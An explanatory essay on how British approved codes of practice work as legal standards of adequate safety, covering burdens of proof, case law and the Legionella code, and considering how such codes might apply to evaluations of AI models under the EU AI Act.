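# Approved codes of practice and comply-or-explain as standards of adequate safety work, and their use for AI model evaluations

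## Safety duties that state a goal, and the codes attached to them

An approved code of practice (ACOP) is official guidance on how to meet a legal safety duty. It has some legal force, which matters most when someone has departed from the code. Suppose a British company sends a cleaner into an empty chemical tank. Under the code for such work, employers should post a second person at the entrance to raise the alarm, but the company gives the cleaner a gas detector and a radio instead. Fumes overcome him and leave him with lasting injuries, and the company is prosecuted. Nobody disputes that it departed from the code. The court has to decide whether the company did enough to keep him safe, and the outcome may depend on what each side has to prove.

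The company's duty comes from the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the main statute on workplace safety in Great Britain. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", its employees' health, safety and welfare at work. Section 3 protects other people the business may put at risk, such as visitors and neighbours. Section 2(2) lists some matters that the duty to employees covers, including safe equipment, safe systems of work, training and supervision, but the employer still has to work out how to enter a tank safely. This is a goal-setting duty, meaning that the law sets a result or a level of care and leaves the method to the person who owes the duty.

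### How much is reasonably practicable

The phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" sets how much an employer must do. Its accepted meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case brought by the widow of a Mr Edwards, who died when a stretch of underground roadway in a coal mine collapsed on him. The Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to *Reasonably Practicable*, a set of training slides from the Barbados Labour Department. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to keep the roof and sides of every such road secure. According to CASCAIDr's summary of the judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach.

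Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner has an excuse only if the two are grossly disproportionate, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, still bases its advice to inspectors on these two passages, though it concedes that the courts have given little other guidance. Edwards is a narrower basis for that advice than its fame suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in a trade magazine for safety professionals, points out that the case was a personal-injury claim, not a prosecution, and that it predates the 1974 Act.

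The gross disproportion test is deliberately weighted towards safety. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours a precaution only when its benefits exceed its costs, but under this test the employer must take the precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefits. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* ("as low as reasonably practicable", risk specialists' name for the same standard) gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is plainly too much, but the same sum is plainly justified to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

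For cases in between, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* has a worked example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Analysts put the chance of it at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At HSE's 2003 value of £1,336,800 for each death prevented, removing the risk of those deaths is worth

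20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,684.

Valuing the injuries in the same way brings the total to £9,283. HSE then multiplies this by a factor to allow for gross disproportion. It thinks the factor is unlikely to exceed 10 here, and concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. The money values have since risen. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, which would make the deaths alone worth £11,320.

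The result depends more on the probability than on the prices. If the true chance of an explosion were 1 in 10,000 a year, the £93,000 would become £930,000, and HSE warns that some inputs to such a calculation may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis by itself as proof that an employer has done enough. It also ignores the size and finances of the business when it judges what is reasonably practicable.

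In everyday inspections, hardly anyone calculates whether the sacrifice needed to reduce a risk is grossly disproportionate to it. Inspectors compare what they find with recognised good practice, and an employer who wants to do something different must show HSE that its measures control the risk at least as well. If a technology is too new to have established practice, the employer follows whatever existing practice applies, asks what more could be done, and does it unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate.

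### Why the Robens Committee wanted general duties

Before 1974 Parliament mostly regulated safety trade by trade and hazard by hazard. In May 1970 the Employment Secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a committee under Lord Robens to review the whole system. About 1,000 people a year were dying at work and half a million were being injured. Robens was a controversial choice. He had left Parliament in 1960 to run the National Coal Board, which Edwards's widow had sued. A tribunal had sharply criticised him over the 1966 Aberfan disaster, when a colliery waste tip slid onto a Welsh village. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) gives these figures and describes the controversy.

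The committee reported in 1972. Its "most fundamental conclusion" was that there are "severe practical limits" to what outside agencies can achieve through negative regulation. Payne (2018) was still quoting this conclusion to Queensland legislators in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*. The committee thought Britain needed a system in which industry did more of the regulating itself.

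Part of the trouble was the volume of law. The committee's report counted nine groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules, and neither Parliament nor the civil service could keep them all up to date. The File-Cutting by Hand Regulations of 1903 were still in force, and rules from 1921 still covered a lead-making process that nobody used any more. Replacements came slowly. Ashton notes that a new regulation under the two main Acts took five years on average to get from first draft to promulgation, and one took fifteen.

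The detailed rules also failed to address most accidents. In 1966 factory inspectors monitored 140 construction sites for six months and recorded 270 reportable accidents, of which they could attribute only 50 to clear breaches of regulations. They thought more regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents involved habits of work, untidy sites and human error. This is decent evidence that the old rules addressed the wrong things, but weaker evidence for general duties, because nobody had shown that a broad duty of care would correct these problems.

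The committee justified that step by arguing that the people who create a risk, and those who work with it, should have the primary responsibility for controlling it. It thought they would not take on that responsibility while the state encouraged them to think of safety as a matter of rules and inspectors. It therefore wanted a general duty on the employer, which does not go out of date when the process changes. It also wanted a single national authority that could issue detailed standards either as codes of practice or as binding law.

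The Trades Union Congress told the committee at the outset that it did not accept a general duty of care as a replacement for specific requirements. It also asked for more inspectors and higher fines. The committee seems to have dismissed this view quickly, according to the historian Chris Sirrs, whom Ashton quotes. In the Commons in June 1973, one member called the report "despairing and superficial". The new Employment Secretary, Maurice Macmillan, replied that there was "no question of substituting codes of practice for regulations" (Hansard, 1973). The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* kept both. Section 1(2) provides for regulations and approved codes, working together, to replace the old statutes step by step while maintaining or improving the standards of protection.

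### Regulations, approved codes and guidance

Three layers of more detailed material therefore sit beneath the general duties. The top layer is regulations, which the Secretary of State makes under section 15 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. An employer who breaks one commits an offence.

HSE approves codes of practice under section 16, after consulting other public bodies and with the consent of the Secretary of State. It can approve all or part of a document that somebody else has drafted. Each approval comes with a notice naming the legal provisions on which the code gives practical guidance. HSE can revise a code by the same procedure, and can withdraw its approval if the Secretary of State agrees. Departing from a code is not in itself an offence, but a departure proved in a prosecution counts against the accused unless the court is satisfied that they met the duty another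 way.

The bottom layer is ordinary guidance, which HSE publishes without a minister's consent and which has no special status in court. However, HSE lists it alongside approved codes as a source of good practice that inspectors can rely on, and *Proving the offence*, HSE's manual for prosecuting its cases, suggests putting guidance in evidence to pre-empt a defence argument.

The defence of the company with the chemical tank depends heavily on which layer contains the advice about a second person at the entrance. If a regulation requires a second person, using a gas detector instead is no defence unless the regulation allows alternatives. If the advice comes from an approved code, the question is whether the detector and radio protected the cleaner well enough. If it comes from ordinary guidance, the prosecution can show it to the court as one piece of evidence among others.

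### The vocabulary of proof

A legal burden is the obligation to prove a disputed fact. In a criminal trial the prosecution normally has this burden for every element of the offence and must prove each one beyond reasonable doubt. Parliament sometimes moves the burden on a particular issue to the accused. Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, for example, an accused employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Davies* (2002) that this is a full legal burden and that it is justified. But HSE explains that the employer need only meet the civil standard, by showing that its case is more likely true than not.

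An evidential burden is lighter than a legal burden. The party who has it must put forward enough evidence for the court to have to consider the point, and the other side must then disprove it. In English criminal law, for example, once there is some evidence of self-defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. If the jury hears the experts on gas detectors and cannot decide who is right, a company with the legal burden on that issue loses, while a company with only an evidential burden wins.

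A presumption lets a court treat a fact as proved without sufficient evidence. In HSE's example, if a sender addressed and posted a letter properly and it never came back, the court will treat the letter as having arrived unless the other side produces enough evidence that it did not. A presumption can help either party, depending on which fact the court treats as proved.

A safe harbour is a rule that treats anyone who follows a code as having met the duty. It does not determine whether anyone else has met it. Under a safe harbour, the company that posted a second person at the tank could not be convicted even if the cleaner was harmed. The company with the gas detector would have to argue that it had met the general duty.

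Comply or explain is a looser arrangement. An organisation may depart from a code if it states the departure and gives its reasons. The rule does not require it to prove to a court that its own method was as good. Readers of the explanation, such as shareholders, judge it and decide how to respond.

### Testing AI models

Legislators have begun to place goal-setting duties on companies that build AI models, including duties to test the models. A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Regulators are particularly interested in tests for dangerous capabilities. In these tests, the tester picks a kind of harm, such as an attack on a computer network, and builds tasks that simulate parts of it. One task might give the model a mock network with known weaknesses and tell it to obtain a certain file. The tester counts how many tasks the model completes and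 compares the result with a reference point, such as how well human specialists do on the same tasks or a level at which the developer has promised to add safeguards.

A model's evaluation score depends partly on how hard the tester tries to bring out its abilities. This effort is called elicitation, and it can include better prompts, access to software tools, additional training and repeated attempts. A model that solves a certain task one time in ten will most likely fail a single attempt and look harmless, but it has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks it or that the tester did not bring it out.

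Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and must aim to identify and reduce systemic risks. The article does not specify the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model should have, or the score that should cause alarm. Section 2 of the 1974 Act leaves similar gaps, although its standard is what is reasonably practicable rather than the state of the art. A code of practice supplies much of the missing detail, and Article 55(2) lets providers show compliance by other adequate means instead.

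Some developers will want to use tests other than the code's. They may believe that their own tests bring out more of a model's ability, or find as much for less money. They may be right, or they may have chosen tests that their models were always going to pass. What should the legal consequences be when a developer departs from the code's tests?

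## How section 17 of the Health and Safety at Work Act treats a breach of an approved code

Under section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, a prosecutor who proves that the accused departed from an approved code may not have to prove the part of the case that the code deals with. How much this helps the prosecutor depends on which duty the accused is charged with breaching. Regulators and lawyers often describe the rule more broadly than its wording allows.

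### How a code gains and loses approval

HSE approves codes under section 16, with the Secretary of State's consent. The codes can cover the general duties in sections 2 to 7, health and safety regulations, and most of the older safety statutes still in force. The Secretary of State can tell HSE which bodies to consult before it asks for consent.

Section 16 does not require HSE to put a code before Parliament, so the minister's consent is the main political check on a text that can help to convict people. In a Commons debate in June 1974, recorded in Hansard (1974), one MP worried that consulting the Secretary of State each time would hold up the new safety commission. The member argued that codes had only "quasi-legal status" and often had to come out quickly to keep up with new industrial processes. The Act nevertheless requires consent. The commission approved codes until 2008, when HSE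 took over the power.

Northern Ireland has a parallel power under a 1978 Order. The regulator there, HSENI (2022), used it to approve two revised HSE codes for offshore installations, one on fires and explosions and one on first aid.

HSE owned 53 approved codes in 2011, according to Löfstedt's review of safety law, *Reclaiming health*. The Law Society of Scotland's *Mending the safety net* reports that he recommended HSE review them all. In 2013 HSE withdrew its code on managing health and safety. Brightmine's *Health and safety* (2013) describes that code and a companion guide as the basis of practical safety management for more than 20 years. The regulations behind the code stayed in force, but section 17 applies only if a code had approval at the time of the alleged offence. Prosecutors therefore could not use the withdrawn code under section 17 against anyone for later conduct.

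### From a departure to a proved breach

For example, regulation 12(5) of the Workplace (Health, Safety and Welfare) Regulations 1992 requires "suitable and sufficient handrails" on staircases that people use to get around a workplace, unless a handrail would obstruct the route. The approved code calls for a "secure and substantial handrail" on at least one side of every staircase, with a similar exception. The Court of Appeal quotes both texts in *Broadfield v Meyrick Estate Management* (2011). Suppose an employer in an old building has fitted a thick rope, threaded through rings on the wall, instead of a rail. An inspector objects, and HSE prosecutes.

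HSE has to charge the employer with breaching regulation 12(5), because under section 17(1) the employer is not liable merely for failing to follow the code. The prosecutor produces the notice of approval, which the court will accept as genuine unless someone proves otherwise. The court then admits the paragraph on handrails in evidence if it appears relevant to the regulation. The prosecutor must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the employer did not do what the paragraph describes, which should be easy here because a rope is not a substantial handrail.

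The court must then identify which matter the departure is relevant to, and section 17(2) covers "any matter which it is necessary for the prosecution to prove". Here, that matter is whether the employer provided suitable and sufficient handrails. Once the prosecutor has proved the departure, the court must treat that matter as proved against the employer, unless it is satisfied that the employer complied with the regulation in some other way. The employer might call an engineer who has tested the rope under load, or show how people of different heights and strengths manage on the stairs. If this evidence satisfies the court that the rope was suitable and sufficient, the charge fails.

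The prosecutor must still prove everything else, including that the regulation applied to the staircase and that the accused was responsible for it. Ignoring a paragraph of the code about cleaning floors would not help to prove a charge about handrails. HSE's prosecution manual is too broad when it treats failure to follow a code as proof that the accused contravened "the legal requirement in question". Under the statute, the failure can count as proof only of the matter to which the code's provision is relevant, and a legal requirement may involve several such matters.

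*Taking care*, an early article in the trade magazine Commercial Motor, compared approved codes with the Highway Code, the official guide for road users. No statute forbids overtaking at a hump-back bridge, but the Highway Code advises against it, and a prosecutor can use that advice as evidence of careless driving. The comparison is right that both kinds of code can be used as evidence, but it understates the effect of breaching an approved code. A court weighs a breach of the Highway Code with the rest of the evidence and may still decide that the driver was careful. Under section 17, once a breach of an approved code is proved, the court must find against the accused on that matter unless it is satisfied that they met the legal requirement in another way.

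The rule probably adds less when the charge is a breach of one of the general duties. Section 17 applies only to matters the prosecution has to prove, and reasonable practicability is not one of them. Section 40 requires the accused employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, whether or not a code exists. In the case of the chemical tank, HSE would have to prove that the company owed the cleaner a duty and exposed him to a risk, and it might use the code to help establish the risk. The company would then have to justify sending him in with a gas detector and a radio. The code would still be important evidence of a precaution that HSE thought employers could take.

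Section 17 therefore has the most effect where a regulation uses a standard such as "suitable and sufficient" with no reference to what is reasonably practicable. With the code, the prosecutor need only show that the rope was not what the code describes, rather than persuade the court that it was unsuitable.

### Who has to persuade the court

Section 17 does not state who must satisfy the court that the accused complied another way, or how sure the court must be. HSE's view is that the accused must do this. On this view, the employer with the rope would have a legal burden to show that the rope was more likely than not good enough.

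Parliament later wrote this reading into the law for nuclear sites. Section 79 of the Energy Act 2013, *Codes of practice* (2020), applies nearly the same rule to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's codes, but treats the matter as proved "unless the defendant proves" compliance in some other way. One can read this as a clearer statement of what section 17 always meant. A defence lawyer could answer that Parliament knew how to place the burden on the defendant explicitly and did not do so in section 17.

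No appeal court appears to have settled the question. HSE's prosecution manual cites *R v Davies* (2002) for its account of section 40 but cites no case for section 17. Any argument about section 17 has to start from *Davies*, because in that case the Court of Appeal considered whether a very similar burden was compatible with the presumption of innocence.

Mr Davies ran a plant-hire firm. A reversing digger had crushed one of his self-employed subcontractors to death. The trial judge told the jury that Davies had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than he had done. The jury convicted him. On appeal he argued that section 40 should impose only an evidential burden, relying on Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the presumption of innocence.

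Section 40 provides that "it shall be for the accused to prove" the limits of what was reasonably practicable, and the court thought this clearly created a legal burden. (Henderson Chambers' *The reverse burden of proof in health and safety prosecutions* (2021), a note by barristers, expresses less certainty that the section is explicit.) The judges accepted that the burden made some inroad into the presumption of innocence, because a jury that was unsure whether Davies could reasonably have done more might convict him only because he had not proved that he couldn't. The state therefore had to show that the burden was justified, necessary and proportionate.

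The court held that placing the burden of proof on the defendant was justified. The Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021) sets out the reasons. The Act regulates people who have chosen to run a business, probably for gain, and who must accept the controls that come with it. They usually know what precautions they took and why, so they should not find the relevant facts hard to prove. If defendants only had to raise the issue, the trial would focus on what the regulator thought they should have done, whereas Parliament wanted it to focus on what they did or ought to have done. In a complicated case, the defendant might also be the only one with the relevant expertise. Davies also did not face prison at that time.

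Before the burden moves, the prosecution must also prove that the defendant owed the duty and fell short of the safety standard, which under section 3 means exposing someone to a risk. *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2022), an online summary of the case, quotes the court as insisting that proof of these things "is not a formality". For example, the cause of an accident may be unknown or open to argument.

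Individuals can now go to prison for up to two years for these offences, so one of the reasons in *Davies* no longer holds. The House of Lords nonetheless approved the decision in *R v Chargot* in 2008, although Lord Hope had difficulty with part of the reasoning. A nursing-home company and one of its directors tried to reopen the question in *AH Ltd*. They were awaiting trial over the death of a resident scalded by bath water. Their lawyers argued that reasonable practicability is part of the definition of the offence, which the prosecution should normally prove. They added that HSE has ample powers to investigate and that both sides call experts in almost every such case. They also pointed out that the Crown has to prove every element of dangerous driving, even though 160,597 people were injured on the roads in 2018.

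These are serious arguments, but the Court of Appeal mostly did not have to answer them because it held that the approval in Chargot was binding. It refused permission to appeal. The section 40 burden therefore stands unless the Supreme Court or Parliament changes it, but AH Ltd adds little to the original justification for it.

Much of that justification would also apply to section 17. An employer who departs from a published code has usually chosen to do so and is well placed to explain the alternative. The prosecution must also prove the departure first. But the concern that only the defendant has the relevant expertise is weaker here, because HSE has already published a method. A defendant could also point out that section 17 expressly applies to matters the prosecution would normally have to prove, and that it lacks the words the court relied on in Davies.

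HSE's reading would probably still prevail. Its manual quotes Lord Steyn in *R v Lambert* (2001), who said that under a legal burden the matter counts as proved unless the accused "satisfies the jury" that the opposite is more likely. Section 17 uses similar wording, and a court that has only seen some evidence for the rope is hardly "satisfied" that the rope was good enough.

Section 17 has decided the outcome of few, if any, reported prosecutions. Davies and AH Ltd both concerned section 40. Accounts of how section 17 works, including HSE's, therefore rest mainly on its wording. The rule may still affect outcomes without this appearing in the law reports, because juries do not give reasons, the reports seldom cover trials in magistrates' courts, and a defendant who has plainly ignored a code may well plead guilty.

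### Whether the alternative must be "equally effective"

Safety advice often states a stricter test than the statute does. Howes Percival, a law firm, advises that an employer who did not follow an approved code must prove that its own measures were "every bit as effective". Others shorten this to "equally effective". Section 17 contains neither phrase. It requires compliance with the legal requirement, whether or not the alternative matches the code. HSE's prosecution manual refers to "suitable alternative measures", which is also less strict than "equally effective".

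The nearest official wording is in HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), under which inspectors should seek assurance that a different method leaves risks no greater than good practice would have done. This guidance covers all recognised good practice, not only approved codes, and is not presented as an interpretation of section 17.

The difference matters when a code asks for more than the law requires in a particular place. Suppose that posting a second person at the entrance to the chemical tank would leave a 1 in 100,000 chance of a death each year, while the detector and radio would leave a chance of 1 in 50,000. The second person would therefore prevent an extra 0.00001 deaths a year. At HSE's current value of £2,264,000 for a fatal injury, this is worth

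0.00001 × £2,264,000 = £22.64 a year.

Even if the court multiplied this by ten to allow for gross disproportion, the company would have to spend only about £226 a year on the improvement. If the second person's wages came to £3,000 a year, the company could argue that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. Its method is less effective than the code's, so it fails the "equally effective" test, but it may still have met its duty under section 2.

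These figures are invented and leave out non-fatal injuries. The company could not rely on this calculation alone, and HSE does not normally accept less protection than current good practice would give. An inspector would probably object, and the company would have to persuade a court. The employer with the rope could not use the argument about cost, because regulation 12(5) makes no allowance for what is reasonably practicable. That employer would have to show that the rope was suitable and sufficient, though not necessarily as good as a rail.

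The stricter test can also be too lenient, because a code may fall behind what is reasonably practicable. An employer could then match the code's level of protection and still break the law. In most cases, though, "equally effective" is sensible advice. An employer who can show that its method protects people as well as an HSE-approved one will usually have a strong defence, and will not need to argue about where the legal minimum lies.

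### Following the code, or only the guidance

HSE's codes include a standard statement that employers who follow the advice "will be doing enough to comply with the law" on the specific matters the code covers (HSE, 2024). Sections 16 and 17 do not provide the safe harbour this implies. Section 17 deals only with people who have not followed a code, and neither section requires a court to acquit someone who has.

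An employer could show HSE's statement to the court, and HSE would look foolish if it prosecuted someone for following its own advice. But others can prosecute too. The Crown Prosecution Service brought the nursing-home case, and a jury might conclude that an employer who followed the code should have done more. HSE's statement also covers only the specific matters on which the code gives advice. In its 2003 instructions to inspectors, HSE warned that good practice alone may not be enough at a high-hazard site if that practice does not fully cover the site's circumstances.

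HSE is more cautious about ordinary guidance, saying that employers who follow it will "normally" be doing enough. Section 17 itself makes a relevant provision of an approved code admissible in evidence, but HSE's *Public documents*, part of its guide to enforcement, advises inspectors that guidance is inadmissible unless an expert introduces it. The expert then has to persuade the court that the guidance describes what the law required.

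An employer can follow HSE's guidance and still breach its duties, as a roofing firm in Wrexham did. The firm was repairing a store roof that had many fragile skylights when an inspector arrived unannounced, disliked the arrangements and issued a prohibition notice, which stops work until the employer puts things right. An employment tribunal cancelled the notice, finding that the firm's method complied with HSE's guidance on roof work and was standard in the industry. According to Estates Gazette's *Wilcox (HM Inspector of Health and Safety) v Survey Roofing Group Ltd*, the inspector won on appeal. However well the firm trained its workers, one of them could still become ill or lose concentration and fall through an uncovered skylight. The firm had not argued that equipment to prevent or limit such a fall was impracticable, so it was in breach of its duties.

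### Codes in notices and civil claims

Section 17 does not apply to an appeal against a notice, because the appeal is not a criminal proceeding. But section 23 of the 1974 Act lets an inspector refer to an approved code when describing the improvement a notice requires, and offer a choice of methods. An inspector could tell the employer with the rope to fit the handrail that the code describes, or could let the employer choose another method. If the employer appealed, the tribunal could consider the code, but no rule would require it to treat any matter as proved.

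Civil courts have no such rule either, though they do use codes. In *Ellis v Bristol City Council* (2007), a care assistant slipped in a pool of urine in a care home corridor. The vinyl floor was slippery when wet, residents often urinated on it, and other people had already slipped there. The Workplace Regulations required the floor to be suitable for its purpose. CASCAIDr's summary, *Ellis v Bristol City Council* (2017), records that the care assistant lost at trial but won on appeal, with her damages cut by a third because the council had warned her of the danger.

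The trial judge had refused to look at the approved code when deciding what "suitable" meant. The Court of Appeal thought this was wrong. Lady Justice Smith held that a code written to help employers comply with regulations can also help a court interpret them. She added that courts should treat a code with caution, because it "may be wrong" and lacks the authority of a judicial decision. Her caution usefully qualifies HSE's promise that following a code is enough.

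Using a code to interpret a regulation can leave an employer with less freedom than the section 17 rule does. Mrs Broadfield fell from the top of a steep staircase at work and fractured her spine. A handrail ran along the straight stretch of stairs but not beside the top two steps. The Court of Appeal read the regulation together with the code and concluded that "suitable and sufficient" meant a secure and substantial handrail on at least one side of the whole staircase. She still lost, because the trial judge had found that she could not have used a rail as she fell.

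This decision could hurt the case of the employer with the rope. Under section 17 he can argue that the rope meets the regulation even though it departs from the code, but that argument is much weaker if the regulation itself requires the kind of handrail that the code describes. A criminal court would have to take that reading seriously because it would be applying the same regulation.

Parliament has since barred most claims of this kind. The Law Society of Scotland reports that the government accepted Löfstedt's recommendation to change regulations that made employers liable however careful they had been. The Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 went further by stopping injured workers from suing for a breach of health and safety regulations unless the regulations themselves allow it. Workers now usually have to prove negligence instead. A claimant in Ellis's position could still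 cite the code as evidence of what a careful employer would have done, but she could not win simply by showing that the floor was unsuitable.

The change may also leave courts with fewer chances to explain what the regulations and their codes mean. In earlier research on hand and arm strain injuries, HSE found that civil courts had probably examined some of the most relevant regulations more often and in more depth than criminal courts.

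## The Legionella code and how another method is proved

HSE's code on Legionella bacteria, known as L8, applies wherever a business uses or stores water and people might breathe in droplets of it. HSE first published it in 1991, and the current edition is *Legionnaires' disease* (2013). An employer who departs from L8 may be able to show a court years of laboratory results, whereas one who hangs a rope on the stairs instead of a handrail can offer little more than an engineer's opinion and a few load tests.

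Small numbers of Legionella bacteria live in rivers and lakes, where they rarely make anyone ill. They multiply in pipes, tanks and cooling towers if the water is between 20 °C and 45 °C, particularly if it is stagnant or if rust, scale and sludge provide nutrients. A shower, cooling tower or hot tub can then spray them into the air. People who inhale the droplets may develop Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia that has killed about one in ten patients in recent large outbreaks. Anyone can catch it, but smokers, people over 45 and people with weak lungs or immune systems are at greater risk.

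### The code and the temperature figures

HSE prints the approved code in bold and the surrounding guidance in plain type. Under the code, the employer or whoever controls the building must have a competent person assess the risk from the whole water system. If there is a foreseeable risk that they can reasonably control, they should appoint a "responsible person" with enough authority and knowledge of the installation to run the precautions.

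An operator that cannot reasonably avoid the risk altogether also needs a written scheme for controlling it. The scheme should include a plan of the system, instructions for running it safely, the precautions to take, the checks and how often to make them, and what to do if a check shows a problem. The responsible person should oversee the monitoring, and the operator should keep the results for at least five years. But a small office with no showers, no stored water and no especially vulnerable occupants may need only the assessment and regular reviews of it.

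The bold text is less specific about how to stop the bacteria growing. The precautions should, "where appropriate", include avoiding water temperatures between 20 °C and 45 °C, preventing stagnation and using water treatment. The bold text gives no temperature for the hot water cylinder or the tap. HSE's *Legionnaires' disease Part 2* (2014), the hot and cold water volume of its technical guidance HSG274, gives those figures. Operators who rely on heat should store hot water at 60 °C or more, and it should reach 50 °C at the tap within one minute (55 °C in healthcare premises). Cold water should stay below 20 °C where possible.

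HSE used to print the technical guidance as the second part of L8, but took it out in 2013. Its policy lead on Legionella said the revised code gave "greater clarity" about which parts were legal requirements and which were guidance, according to Lincolnshire County Council's *Controlling Legionella Bacteria* (2013). The split also lets HSE update the technical figures without asking a minister to approve a new code. It has since produced a second edition of the hot and cold water volume, which IHS's catalogue entry *Legionnaires' disease* lists as current.

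A few degrees can therefore change the legal position. Hot water that reaches the tap at 48 °C is below the figure in the guidance but above the range that operators should avoid under L8. A prosecutor with no other complaint could not use section 17 and would need expert evidence to prove that 48 °C was too cool. Water at 43 °C is within the range, so the prosecutor could at least argue that the operator departed from the code.

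### A building that runs its hot water at 43 °C

Suppose a firm occupies an old office block with showers for its staff. The pipes are long and poorly insulated, and the boiler cannot keep the furthest taps at 50 °C. The firm lowers its hot water to 43 °C and installs an ionisation unit, which passes a small electric current between copper and silver electrodes to release ions of both metals into the water. At the right concentrations, the ions control Legionella and can penetrate biofilm, the layer of slime in which the bacteria shelter. *Controlling Legionella pneumophila in water systems at reduced hot water temperatures* (2019) describes a trial of this method at 43 °C, but in a new building with new pipes, so the firm cannot assume that its own system would behave the same way.

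An employee then catches Legionnaires' disease, and HSE prosecutes the firm under regulation 7 of the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002. An employer must prevent its employees' exposure to hazardous substances, including harmful bacteria, or control it adequately if prevention is not reasonably practicable. An office cannot reasonably be expected to do without water, so the dispute is about whether the firm controlled the exposure adequately.

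The prosecutor proves that the firm employed the people who used the showers, that the showers could expose them to Legionella, and that L8 was in force. The firm's temperature records show that the water was at 43 °C for months. If the court accepts that this departed from the code, on HSE's reading of section 17 the firm has to show that its control was more likely than not adequate.

The firm could first deny that it had departed from the code. The precautions apply only "where appropriate", and water treatment is one of them, so a firm that treats its water instead of heating it has arguably chosen another precaution from the same list. This ambiguity helps the firm because the prosecutor has to prove the departure beyond reasonable doubt. A careful prosecutor would also look for a departure that is harder to explain away, such as a missing written scheme or months without monitoring.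 HSE lists regulation 7 among the provisions to which the written scheme relates, so the lack of a scheme would be relevant to whether the firm controlled the risk.

### The evidence the firm would need

HSE accepts in principle that the firm can do this. Under its technical guidance, an operator that does not need very hot water for a kitchen or laundry can lower the temperature and rely on biocides, which kill or suppress micro-organisms. The biocides need "meticulous" control and monitoring to be "equally effective". HSE uses "equally effective", the phrase that lawyers wrongly read into section 17, as a technical aim and not as the legal test.

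The firm's evidence would begin with a new risk assessment, because changing the water system is a reason to review the old one. A competent person would need to explain why ionisation suited the building's age, layout and water chemistry. The written scheme should contain the manufacturer's data on effectiveness, the target concentrations and what to do if the water doesn't meet them. The firm should also have lowered the temperature in stages, measuring the bacteria and the treatment at each stage and continuing only after confirming that the treatment was working.

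After that, the case depends on routine measurements. The 2014 guidance gives figures for both methods:

| | Heat | Copper and silver ionisation |
|---|---|---|
| Level to maintain | At least 60 °C in storage, and 50 °C at the tap within a minute | More than 0.2 mg of copper and 0.02 mg of silver per litre at the tap |
| Upper limit | Depends on the risk of scalding | 2.0 mg of copper and 0.1 mg of silver per litre in water for domestic use |
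| Routine checks | Monthly at key taps, usually including the nearest and furthest | Weekly on the release of ions, monthly at the key taps |
| Laboratory tests for Legionella | When the operator has reason to doubt its controls, or people at the site are especially vulnerable | Monthly at first if the water is cooler than usual, then as results allow |

The laboratory tests measure the bacteria that the treatment is meant to control. The laboratory grows them from a water sample and reports the number of colony-forming units per litre. If a few samples contain between 100 and 1,000 units, the operator should test again, and should review its controls if the result is similar. If most samples are in that range, it should review the controls immediately and consider disinfecting the system. If any sample is above 1,000, it should test again and review the controls immediately, then possibly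 disinfect the system.

One clear result proves little. HSE warns that Legionella are hard to detect reliably and that a negative result "is no guarantee" that the system is free of them. Suppose that bacteria have colonised one tap in ten, and that the firm tests five taps at random each month. Even if the laboratory never misses bacteria in a sample, the chance that all five samples are clear is

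0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

After a year of such tests, the chance that all 60 samples are clear falls to

0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.002.

A year of clear results is therefore much stronger evidence than a single month's, provided the firm varies the taps it tests. If it tests the same five convenient taps every month, it could miss the colonised ones indefinitely.

The firm's defence could also fail because of its own records. At 43 °C, the water is not hot enough to protect the system if the ionisation unit fails, so HSE wants operators to check such systems at least weekly. A log that stops a month before the employee fell ill would be very damaging, as would good readings beside the unit but poor ones at the furthest shower. In hard water areas, scale can coat the electrodes and reduce the supply of ions, and a water softener in the wrong place can remove the ions. The court would also want to know what the firm did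 about any high count. Clear samples taken immediately after a disinfection would not help much, because HSE warns that they may be falsely negative and advises waiting at least two days before sampling.

A hospital would have a harder case, because under the 2014 guidance healthcare premises with patients at increased risk may not lower the temperature of stored water below 60 °C and rely mainly on a biocide instead. A hospital that did so would struggle to persuade a court that its controls were adequate.

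### Prosecutions after outbreaks

The manufacturer Faltec Europe was convicted even though it had treated its water. Five people were infected in two outbreaks. Tuckers Solicitors' *Legionnaires Disease* explains that the bacteria grew because Faltec had failed to supervise the contractor responsible for the biocide. The company pleaded guilty, and according to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2019), the sentencing judge put its culpability at the top end of medium. The dangers of Legionella were well known, and an approved code in force at the time had identified the danger of "dead legs", lengths of pipe in which water rarely moves.

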